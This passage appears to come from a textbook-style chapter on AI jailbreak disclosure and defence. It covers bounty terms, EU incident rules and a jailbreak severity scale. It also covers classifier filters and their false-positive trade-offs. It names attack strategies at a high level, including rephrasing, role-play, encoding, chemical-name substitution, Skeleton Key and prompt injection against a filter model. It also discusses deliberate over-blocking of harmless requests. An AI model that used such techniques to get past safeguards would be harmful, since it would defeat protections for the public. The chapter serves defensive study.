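Some of this evidence is personal experience, and both writers would benefit from better treatment of outside testers, but anyone can check the terms of the bounties. Google has said publicly that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, it could acknowledge a report and say what it plans to do.

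Developers have a better argument for secrecy: a published jailbreak can hurt people before there is a fix. Software companies solved this with a temporary embargo, in which the researcher keeps quiet for a few months, the company releases a patch, and then both publish. An embargo works less well for an LLM because the company may never have a complete patch. If a mitigation cuts an attack's success rate from 60% to 2%, the developer could say that the weakness is still open and ask for silence indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has deployed a fix or a responsible disclosure period has ended, while keeping the full prompts and harmful outputs secret. That seems a fair compromise, although a skilled attacker may need only the high-level description.

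Legal worries discourage researchers from reporting problems and developers from responding. A researcher who tries to draw harmful outputs from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. The developer may worry that a record of the report will help someone sue it later for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this worry explains some of the developers' silence, though they have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report because of it.

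### Proposals for a better system

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that flaw reporting in AI lags far behind flaw reporting in software security. They made three proposals. Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover many sorts of flaw, with a legal safe harbour (a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow the rules). The field should build shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone affected, because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models. They use the word "flaw" to include problems such as biased answers, which would not count as security vulnerabilities. The bank's unwanted fund recommendation would probably count as a flaw.

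A developer that offers a safe harbour promises not to take action against researchers, so an attacker it catches can claim to be one. The rules of engagement address most of this problem, for example by requiring a prompt private report, which an attacker has no reason to send.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to immediately narrow their NDAs, adopt a public rubric for rating jailbreaks, keep reporting routes open all year, and regularly share data with each other. They propose then handing most of the work to an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would send it one report. Its staff would check and grade the finding, tell all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and start the embargo. After a fix, the clearinghouse would pay a bounty from developers' contributions and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

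Software has had a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the US, receives reports and coordinates the response among vendors, and no vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Developers don't have to respond to the reports it sends them. A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would hold working attacks on every major model, so it would need very good security.

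The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already has a private information-sharing agreement, reached in March 2025 and described in *FMF Information Sharing*. Members share threats, worrying capabilities, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, stresses getting usable information to the right people in time. The agreement helps with a jailbreak that works on several members' models, provided one of them receives the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

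### What European law requires

The law requires limited reporting. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these companies on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.

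The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

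| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Other groups have copied the idea. METR's (2025) template safety framework for developers includes incident reports with deadlines that depend on severity.

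A red-team finding is usually not a serious incident, because nobody has been hurt. Under these definitions, Barton-Cooper's chemical-weapons jailbreak would have required a report only if someone had used it to do harm. The rules also don't oblige a developer to answer a researcher's email. The bank has no duty under them either, since it uses another company's model, though its financial regulator may want to hear about customers who received unauthorised advice. For most findings, then, the developer decides how serious the problem is and how fast to respond.

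### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies share a scale for severity, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. A vendor and a hospital can therefore agree that a flaw scored 9.8 deserves attention before one scored 4.3. Jailbreaks had no equivalent scale that the major developers accepted.

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in mid-2026, after a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had led the US government to restrict the model (discussed in a later section). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity programme. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An evaluator determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

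| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
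| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse, but the first concerns skill at hacking and the second concerns skill at using LLMs. A jailbreak that takes a lot of clever prompting but produces an expert-level attack would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. If the model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only one is real, the attacker needs expertise to identify it, so the capability gain is lower.

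The evaluator starts with capability gain, which runs from 0 to 4. If it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique may be. Otherwise the evaluator adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Anthropic's staff may then raise that level if they think the rubric has underestimated the danger, but they may never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

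- one output is alarming enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software
- no mitigation is likely soon
- the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with another open finding.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's worked examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, of the kind found in common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

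Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, and calls the scale logarithmic in spirit. This gives a reason for adding the scores. Suppose the risk from a jailbreak is roughly its capability gain *G* multiplied by its breadth *B*, its ease of use *E* and its discoverability *D*. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(risk) = log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D*

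If each axis score stands for one of those logarithms, the total tracks the overall risk. The formula fails when the gain is zero, because the product is then zero but the sum of the scores can still be large. Without the rule that stops the scoring at zero gain, a useless trick that everyone knew about could get a medium rating.

### The same output on two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used Java logging tool Log4j. When the flaw became public in December 2021, NIST gave it a CVSS severity score of 10 out of 10 (Beraud, 2024).

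If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else, the jailbreak would have been severe, because the attacker would have gained something very valuable. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The jailbreak might have worked on nothing else and so scored zero for breadth. But a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of the listed reasons for raising a severity level, so the final rating could have been higher even if the total score was low.

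If someone jailbreaks a current model and gets the same output, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops there. Log4Shell's CVSS score would still be 10, because CVSS rates the flaw in Log4j, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options.

The Skeleton Key jailbreak worked on many models and many forbidden subjects, it was fairly easy to use, and after June 2024 anyone could read about it. But if the models of 2024 could offer a hacker little beyond what was already available, an evaluator might reasonably have rated it CJS-0. The same technique could be critical on a much stronger model, so a developer that files away a CJS-0 finding should look at it again before releasing its next model.

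### Disputes over the scale

One complaint is that scores on the axes depend on opinion. To score capability gain, an evaluator has to know what all the available tools can do and guess how much time an expert would save. Two honest evaluators might give a 2 and a 3, and that difference could move the finding into another band.

CVSS also depends on opinion, but its designers did much of the judging in advance. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), they sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, had experts compare the groups, and used the comparisons to rank them by severity. Experts also helped set the boundaries between severity bands. Someone rating a new flaw only has to fill in the fields. Anthropic's draft describes no comparable exercise, but the partners could run one by giving the same fifty old jailbreaks to several evaluators and revising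 the rubric where their ratings disagree. Even a rough scale would improve on the present situation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that a finding one developer puts in its top category may barely interest another.

The moving baseline is a harder problem. Comparing a jailbreak with what other models already offer is sensible in principle, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5, which it tries to block only from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. But someone must decide what counts as widely available. If one careless company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, every other company's jailbreaks get lower severity ratings, even though more dangerous tools are now available. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy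 and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question that might benefit from a common industry approach. At a minimum, each rating should include a date and a list of the tools the evaluator compared.

A jailbreak's discoverability score can also change over time. It is zero if a researcher reports the jailbreak in confidence, but rises to the maximum if the researcher posts it online. A developer that based bounties on the CJS level would therefore pay more for leaked jailbreaks. Anthropic's cyber programme avoids this problem because it pays no bounties. A programme that did pay could base the amount on the other three axes.

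The most serious objection is probably that developers rate the severity of findings about their own models. Developers like to announce that their models withstood months of attack, so they have a reason to call a finding minor. They could get around the rule against lowering a level because they also assign the four scores that produce it. For example, a developer who wanted a lower rating could give capability gain a 1 instead of a 2. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring system, and suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities of all kinds, which had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so the recommendation is not neutral.

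Anthropic's best reply is that it published the rubric, so an outside expert can score a finding independently and identify any axis the developer scored wrongly. That helps only if the expert is allowed to see the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add a right of appeal to an independent expert. If the developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the case would appear in published statistics. Developers have been slow to accept this sort of check elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

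The scale also covers only cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want equivalents for other catastrophic risks. Some of it would transfer easily, such as rating how much a jailbreak helps a would-be poisoner beyond what a library offers. Breadth would need more thought, because a jailbreak that gives reliable instructions for only one pathogen is extremely narrow but might be the worst finding of the year. Anthropic could use its discretion to raise the level in such a case, but a scale for biology should not have to depend on exceptions for its most important findings.

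Resilient Cyber's other criticism comes from experience with CVSS, which rates a flaw regardless of where it is. A critical flaw on a disconnected machine may matter less than a medium one on a public website. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better for companies than picking at random. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has since stopped basing repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS, and uses a decision procedure that takes more account of circumstances. Security teams can also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days.

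CJS has the same gap. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Jailbreaks also have no equivalent of the exploit-prediction system. Building one would require data on which techniques attackers actually use, and most of that data is in developers' private logs.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria are close to the first three CJS axes, so the main change seems to be who sponsors the system. The CJS draft came from Anthropic and its partners, and Anthropic did not name OpenAI among them, but OpenAI does belong to the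 Forum. If all the Forum's members used the same scale, it would be much harder for one of them to call a finding trivial when another had called it critical.

The Forum's members are still the companies whose models get jailbroken, so its involvement does little to answer the objection about self-grading. There is also some risk of having too many scales. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another one modelled on CVSS, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, which gives weight to how many models and vendors a technique affects. The four CJS axes do not measure this directly. That weighting would have put Skeleton Key near the top. A researcher could now get very different ratings for the same finding, depending on which scale the recipient prefers.

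### Rating the bank's finding

The bank couldn't use any of these scales to rate the severity of its finding. The finding involves no hacking, so CJS doesn't apply. But the bank can still use the scales' questions, replacing capability gain with "harm to customers".

The harm is moderate. A customer might move savings into an unsuitable fund, and the bank might have to compensate them and explain itself to the regulator. The availability of fund tips online lowers the severity less than existing tools would for a cyberattack, because the assistant's tips carry the bank's name and a customer has reason to trust them. To judge breadth, the blue team should check whether the same rewording also gets the assistant to give tax advice or discuss another customer's account. The technique is easy to use because it takes one message, and easy to discover because customers who want a recommendation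 will naturally rephrase a question that the assistant has declined.

The team then considers the circumstances that CVSS and CJS leave out. If the assistant talks to 10,000 customers a day, 1% of them ask about investments in roughly the tester's words, and the attack success rate is 15%, the bank gives about 15 unauthorised recommendations a day. If the assistant could also buy the fund on the customer's behalf, the bank should probably switch off that tool the same afternoon. Because the assistant only talks, a medium rating might be sensible, with a week to put a mitigation in place. The rating would go up if the team finds in the logs that customers have already acted on the advice.

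The bank should write down the reasons along with the rating, because someone will want to lower the rating when the week is nearly over and the fix is not ready.

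## Filters built from discovered attacks

The bank gave itself a week to address the finding, and the two quickest fixes take minutes. It can add the tester's sentence to a blocklist, a list of phrases that software rejects before they reach the model. It can also edit the system prompt, perhaps to say that the rule about investments applies however the customer words the question.

A blocklist entry stops one exact string. If the tester's message contains ten words that each have two reasonable synonyms, there are 3^10, or 59,049, versions of it, and the bank has blocked one. The bank could block something shorter, such as the word "fund", but then a customer could not ask how large an emergency fund should be. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that matches many similar strings, so it covers more rewordings. But it matches characters rather than meaning, so the same request in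 Spanish would get through.

An edited system prompt handles reworded attacks better because the model responds to the rule's meaning. But, as with Mindgard's medical assistant, it reduces the risk without removing it, and a strict rule may stop the assistant from explaining index funds. Both fixes are worth making on the first day if the bank then follows them with a better one.

### From a few attacks to a filter

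A more lasting fix is to treat the tester's message as one example of a strategy and train a classifier to recognise that strategy. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this soon after each new attack appears. They doubted that any defence built in advance could withstand every jailbreak, because attackers had publicly broken many new defences within hours of release.

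The blue team first groups known attacks by strategy. Suppose one customer gets a fund recommendation by rephrasing the request, and another gets one by asking for a scene in a novel about a financial adviser. The two attacks belong in separate groups even if the assistant named the same fund both times, because future attackers will probably reuse these strategies with different requests.

An LLM then writes variants of each attack by summarising the strategy in an example and applying it to other forbidden requests. Peng and colleagues, who call this proliferation, had an LLM make 1,000 attempts per strategy. Many were poor imitations of the original attack.

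The classifier also needs harmless examples, and the most useful ones resemble the attacks. If every training message about funds is an attack, the classifier will probably learn to block the whole subject. The bank should include questions such as what an index fund charges, and innocent requests in the attackers' style, such as a scene in which the fictional adviser complains about the weather.

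Training adjusts the classifier until it gives high scores to attacks and low scores to harmless messages. The blue team then chooses a threshold and blocks every message that scores above it. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more attacks through. One sensible method is to run the classifier on a large sample of ordinary messages and pick the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate under an agreed limit.

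### How well rapid response works

Peng and colleagues compared five defences on six published jailbreak strategies, including Skeleton Key. They gave each defence a few successful attacks, sometimes only one per strategy, then tested it on new attacks of the same kind and on unseen variants, to simulate an attacker who adapts. For example, if the observed attacks hid a request in one code, the unseen variant used a different code. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind Meta's Llama Guard 2 input filter.

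| Defence | How it uses the observed attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | An LLM writes patterns that match the attacks and their variants | Very good on familiar attacks, much worse on unseen variants |
| Guard fine-tuning | The blue team trains the input filter further on attacks, variants and harmless messages | Best on both |
| Embedding | Software turns each message into numbers that represent its meaning, and a simple statistical model separates attacks from the rest | Much worse on unseen variants |
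| Guard few-shot | The input filter sees the five most similar known attacks beside each new message | Held up better than regex on unseen variants |
| Defence prompt | An LLM writes a reminder that software adds to the end of the user's message | Sometimes better on unseen variants, but gained little from generated examples |

With one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on unseen variants. Much of this reduction came from the generated variants. Guard fine-tuning left an attack success rate of about 12% across both kinds of test without them, compared with 1.3% after 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each strategy. The same extra data only halved the success rate against the regex and embedding filters.

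Guard fine-tuning also barely increased refusals of harmless questions, but the harmless training examples and the questions used to count refusals both came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result. A bank's customers write differently from WildChat's users, so the bank would need to count refusals on its own customers' questions.

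The unseen variants were also close relatives of the attacks the filter had trained on. A truly new strategy will work until someone notices it, and Peng and colleagues assume that a later check of the model's outputs will find it. This is acceptable for harms that build up slowly, since the bank can survive a few dozen bad recommendations while it retrains a filter. It is not acceptable when even one answer could help someone make a nerve agent. An attacker who knows how the defender responds may also be able to evade that response.

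One of the six attacks also showed that the input filter was vulnerable to prompt injection. The filter was itself an LLM, and text addressed to it inside the message it was checking could mislead it.

### Rapid response in a commercial product

Later systems have tried to automate more of the work. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for messages that are unlike the filter's training data and trains the filter on them. It needed a median of two training updates to reach its best defence against a new wave of attacks, though the hardest wave took 38. This method works only if the attack looks unusual, and a request for help with illegal gambling, for example, may be written in ordinary language.

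*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial filter from the security company Sangfor since April 2026. Sangfor's blue team collects new jailbreaks from customers, red-team exercises, research papers and security forums. The system also sends the blue team clusters of live messages that are very different in meaning from anything in the training data. After the blue team confirms a threat, it supplies a description and at least 30 examples.

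Software handles most of the remaining steps. An LLM infers rewriting rules from examples of a new jailbreak and applies them to requests that staff have already labelled harmful or harmless. Each variant starts with the original request's label, and another check looks for mistakes. This produces about 4,000 training examples. The system keeps all those that the current filter classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and a smaller share of the rest.

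That selection matters because a filter can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. Sangfor's original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. A blue team that counted only successful attacks would have thought the filter needed no work on role-play. On gambling, the filter caught only 43% of harmful requests. After retraining, it caught at least 97% in both categories and blocked under 2% of harmless messages.

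An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs an extra stage of training, but staff work on it for only about two hours. Sangfor's staff took 40 to 90 hours to do the same job by hand. Over two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the LLMs that write the examples are weak in such languages too. It also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it would not help much with a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation.

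Several of the researchers work at Sangfor, and the main tests used Sangfor's own traffic. But the filter also did well on three published attacks that the team reproduced separately. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each update because an attacker might be able to corrupt the filter by feeding false examples into a fully automatic system.

### Filters built from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from rules instead of waiting for an attack. Its "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden content in plain language. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry. An LLM without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. Other software then translates them, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style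 of known jailbreaks. Red-team findings are most useful in this last step. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules and generate the training data again.

The system has an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier rescores the reply after every token, so it can cut off a harmful answer partway through without making users wait for a complete reply.

Anthropic first had people attack a prototype. It invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and an estimated 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by Anthropic's estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One seemed to meet that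 standard, but a programming error had let through as many as 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version with smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. It cut the success rate of a large set of computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. This increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the computation needed for each answer by 23.7%.

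People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, but it was the later version that had the low refusal rate on harmless requests. These results therefore don't show that a single filter withstood 3,000 hours of attack while refusing almost nothing harmless.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included encoding text, role-playing, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

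The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have retrained them once it saw a technique working. Even so, outsiders found a universal jailbreak in less than a week.

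### Judging both sides of a conversation

Swapping words works because an output classifier reads only the reply. If the user has got the model to call a chemical a food flavouring, the reply may look like a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This also helps against attackers who scatter fragments of a request through a long document, since the model tends to put the fragments together in its reply.

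Such disguises make the model worse at its job, which is a drawback for the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% under one disguise and 49% under another. The gap between the two disguised scores worried Cunningham and colleagues, who expect attackers to find disguises that lower performance less.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, the final system begins with a much cheaper check called a linear probe. As a model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

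p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, and *b* a constant. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which the system treats as the probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

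If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than alone. The system can also tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because each one only triggers a second check. Anthropic ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused only 0.05%.

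| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the new design adds roughly 1% to computing, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. It also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But a more recent version of the old design has a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the table, so most of that drop probably came from something other than the new design, such as better training or different thresholds.

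The evidence that the new system is harder to break is encouraging but thin. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that answered more than five of the eight test questions in reasonable detail. At the old system's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If the new system were no better than the old one, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. They found no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, did find some for the version in the third row.

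### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong blocks when nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a developer receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day, and its classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Each day the classifier blocks 95 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests, so under 1% of its blocks are correct.

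In general, if there are *A* attacks and *H* harmless requests, and the classifier catches a share *c* of the attacks and blocks a share *f* of the harmless requests, then

share of blocks that are correct = *Ac* / (*Ac* + *Hf*)

Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise the share of correct blocks only to about 1.9%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block no more than 95 of 10 million harmless requests, or about one in 105,000.

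At the bank, by contrast, about 100 of the 10,000 customers who use the assistant each day ask for a recommendation in roughly the tester's words. The same classifier would correctly block 95 of them and wrongly block about 10 other customers, so about 90% of its blocks would be correct. A vendor could honestly call the classifier excellent based on the bank's trial, even though the developer would have good reason to call it a nuisance.

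One block is very weak evidence that a user means harm, so it would be unfair for the developer to suspend an account because of it. Several blocks on one account are better evidence, but some harmless users are wrongly blocked more often than others. A chemistry teacher might trigger a chemical-weapons filter every week, while most people never do.

### The safety margin

A developer may still accept thousands of wrong blocks if a missed attack would be much worse. Suppose that a wrong block does harm *C*, a missed attack does harm *M*, and a request has probability *p* of being an attack. Blocking does an average harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and allowing does *pM*. It is therefore better to block whenever

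*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. If it is a million times as bad, the developer should allow only requests that are almost certainly safe. The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks for this reason.

Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave Claude Fable 5 a much larger safety margin for cybersecurity than any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. The margin also protects against minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches requests that were probably harmless, and needs a better jailbreak to reach the dangerous ones. The Resilient Cyber writer found that blocked requests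 went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
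| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a certificate | Allow, although some requests will fall in the safety margin |

The safety margin overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use and includes some benign requests. Blocking high-risk dual use is harder to justify, since penetration testers do this work for a living. An honest tester and a criminal may send identical requests, and the difference is whether the target's owner has given permission. Even a perfect classifier could not determine that from the text, so verifying users would help more here than improving the classifier.

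It is hard to say how much the margin inconveniences users. Tech Jacks Solutions reports an early Anthropic figure that Fable 5's classifier sent fewer than 5% of sessions to the weaker model. As the site points out, that average is of little use to someone whose work regularly triggers the classifier, and developers were complaining about blocks on routine backend work. Anthropic retrained a classifier in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak, and the retrained version flagged harmless coding requests even more often. That month a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users "may experience more false positives" while the company refined its classifiers against new threats.

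A developer can narrow the margin later, as Anthropic did for biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. In August 2026 the company said this had cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5.

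Anthropic could have got a similar drop by raising the threshold, but that would have let more dangerous requests through. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error because the classifier gets better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which leaves some doubt about how much more it misses than the old one.

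The bank needs only a small margin because a wrong recommendation might cost it a few thousand pounds, and a customer who cannot get a simple answer about savings may take their money elsewhere.

### Tests of filter products

If the bank buys a filter, it needs to know how well the filter handles attacks its makers have not seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available filters, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba, on 935 harmful prompts and 510 harmless ones. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as business or research.

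Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped by 6.5 points, the smallest fall of the ten, but it and NVIDIA's filter sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. The LlamaGuard filters caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful prompts, but they allowed 97% to 99% of harmless ones, so a customer who tried one on ordinary traffic would have seen few errors.

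Young suspects that some filters had trained on the public prompts. This is plausible, but the new prompts were also unusually subtle, so they might have been harder for any filter. The sample is small, but its margin of error of about 8 percentage points cannot explain a 57-point fall.

Fewer figures are publicly available for commercial filters, and some come from competitors. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which introduces its own filter, measured how often several products blocked harmless messages. The last column shows how many of 10,000 harmless messages each product would block at that rate. That is about as many messages as the bank would receive in a day if each customer sent one.

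| Filter | False-positive rate | Wrong blocks per 10,000 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% | 220 |
| GuardrailAgent | 1.6% | 160 |
| PromptGuard | 0.6% | 60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% | 10 |

A filter that blocks almost nothing will have very few false positives, so these rates don't show which filter is best. Results also depend on what each filter's makers consider harmful. Ming and colleagues scored filters from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines catching attacks with avoiding wrong blocks. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 93 on harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, but 21 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. The low score may be due as much to a different policy about what to block as to a technical weakness.

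*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a single detector, lists other reasons why published results are hard to compare. Vendors choose their own test data, tune their filters separately for each dataset, define attacks differently, and often don't disclose their thresholds. Undisclosed thresholds are especially misleading, since any vendor can catch more attacks by lowering the threshold. It would be fairer to set every filter to the same false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and count the attacks each one catches.

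The bank could run this comparison itself with attacks it has never published and harmless questions from its own logs. It would need many questions, because even if a filter wrongly blocks none of 1,000, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, three times the limit. If it wrongly blocks none of 10,000, the rate could be at most about 0.03%. The bank could collect that many questions in a day or two, once someone had removed the attacks.

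## Retraining the model on the attacks found

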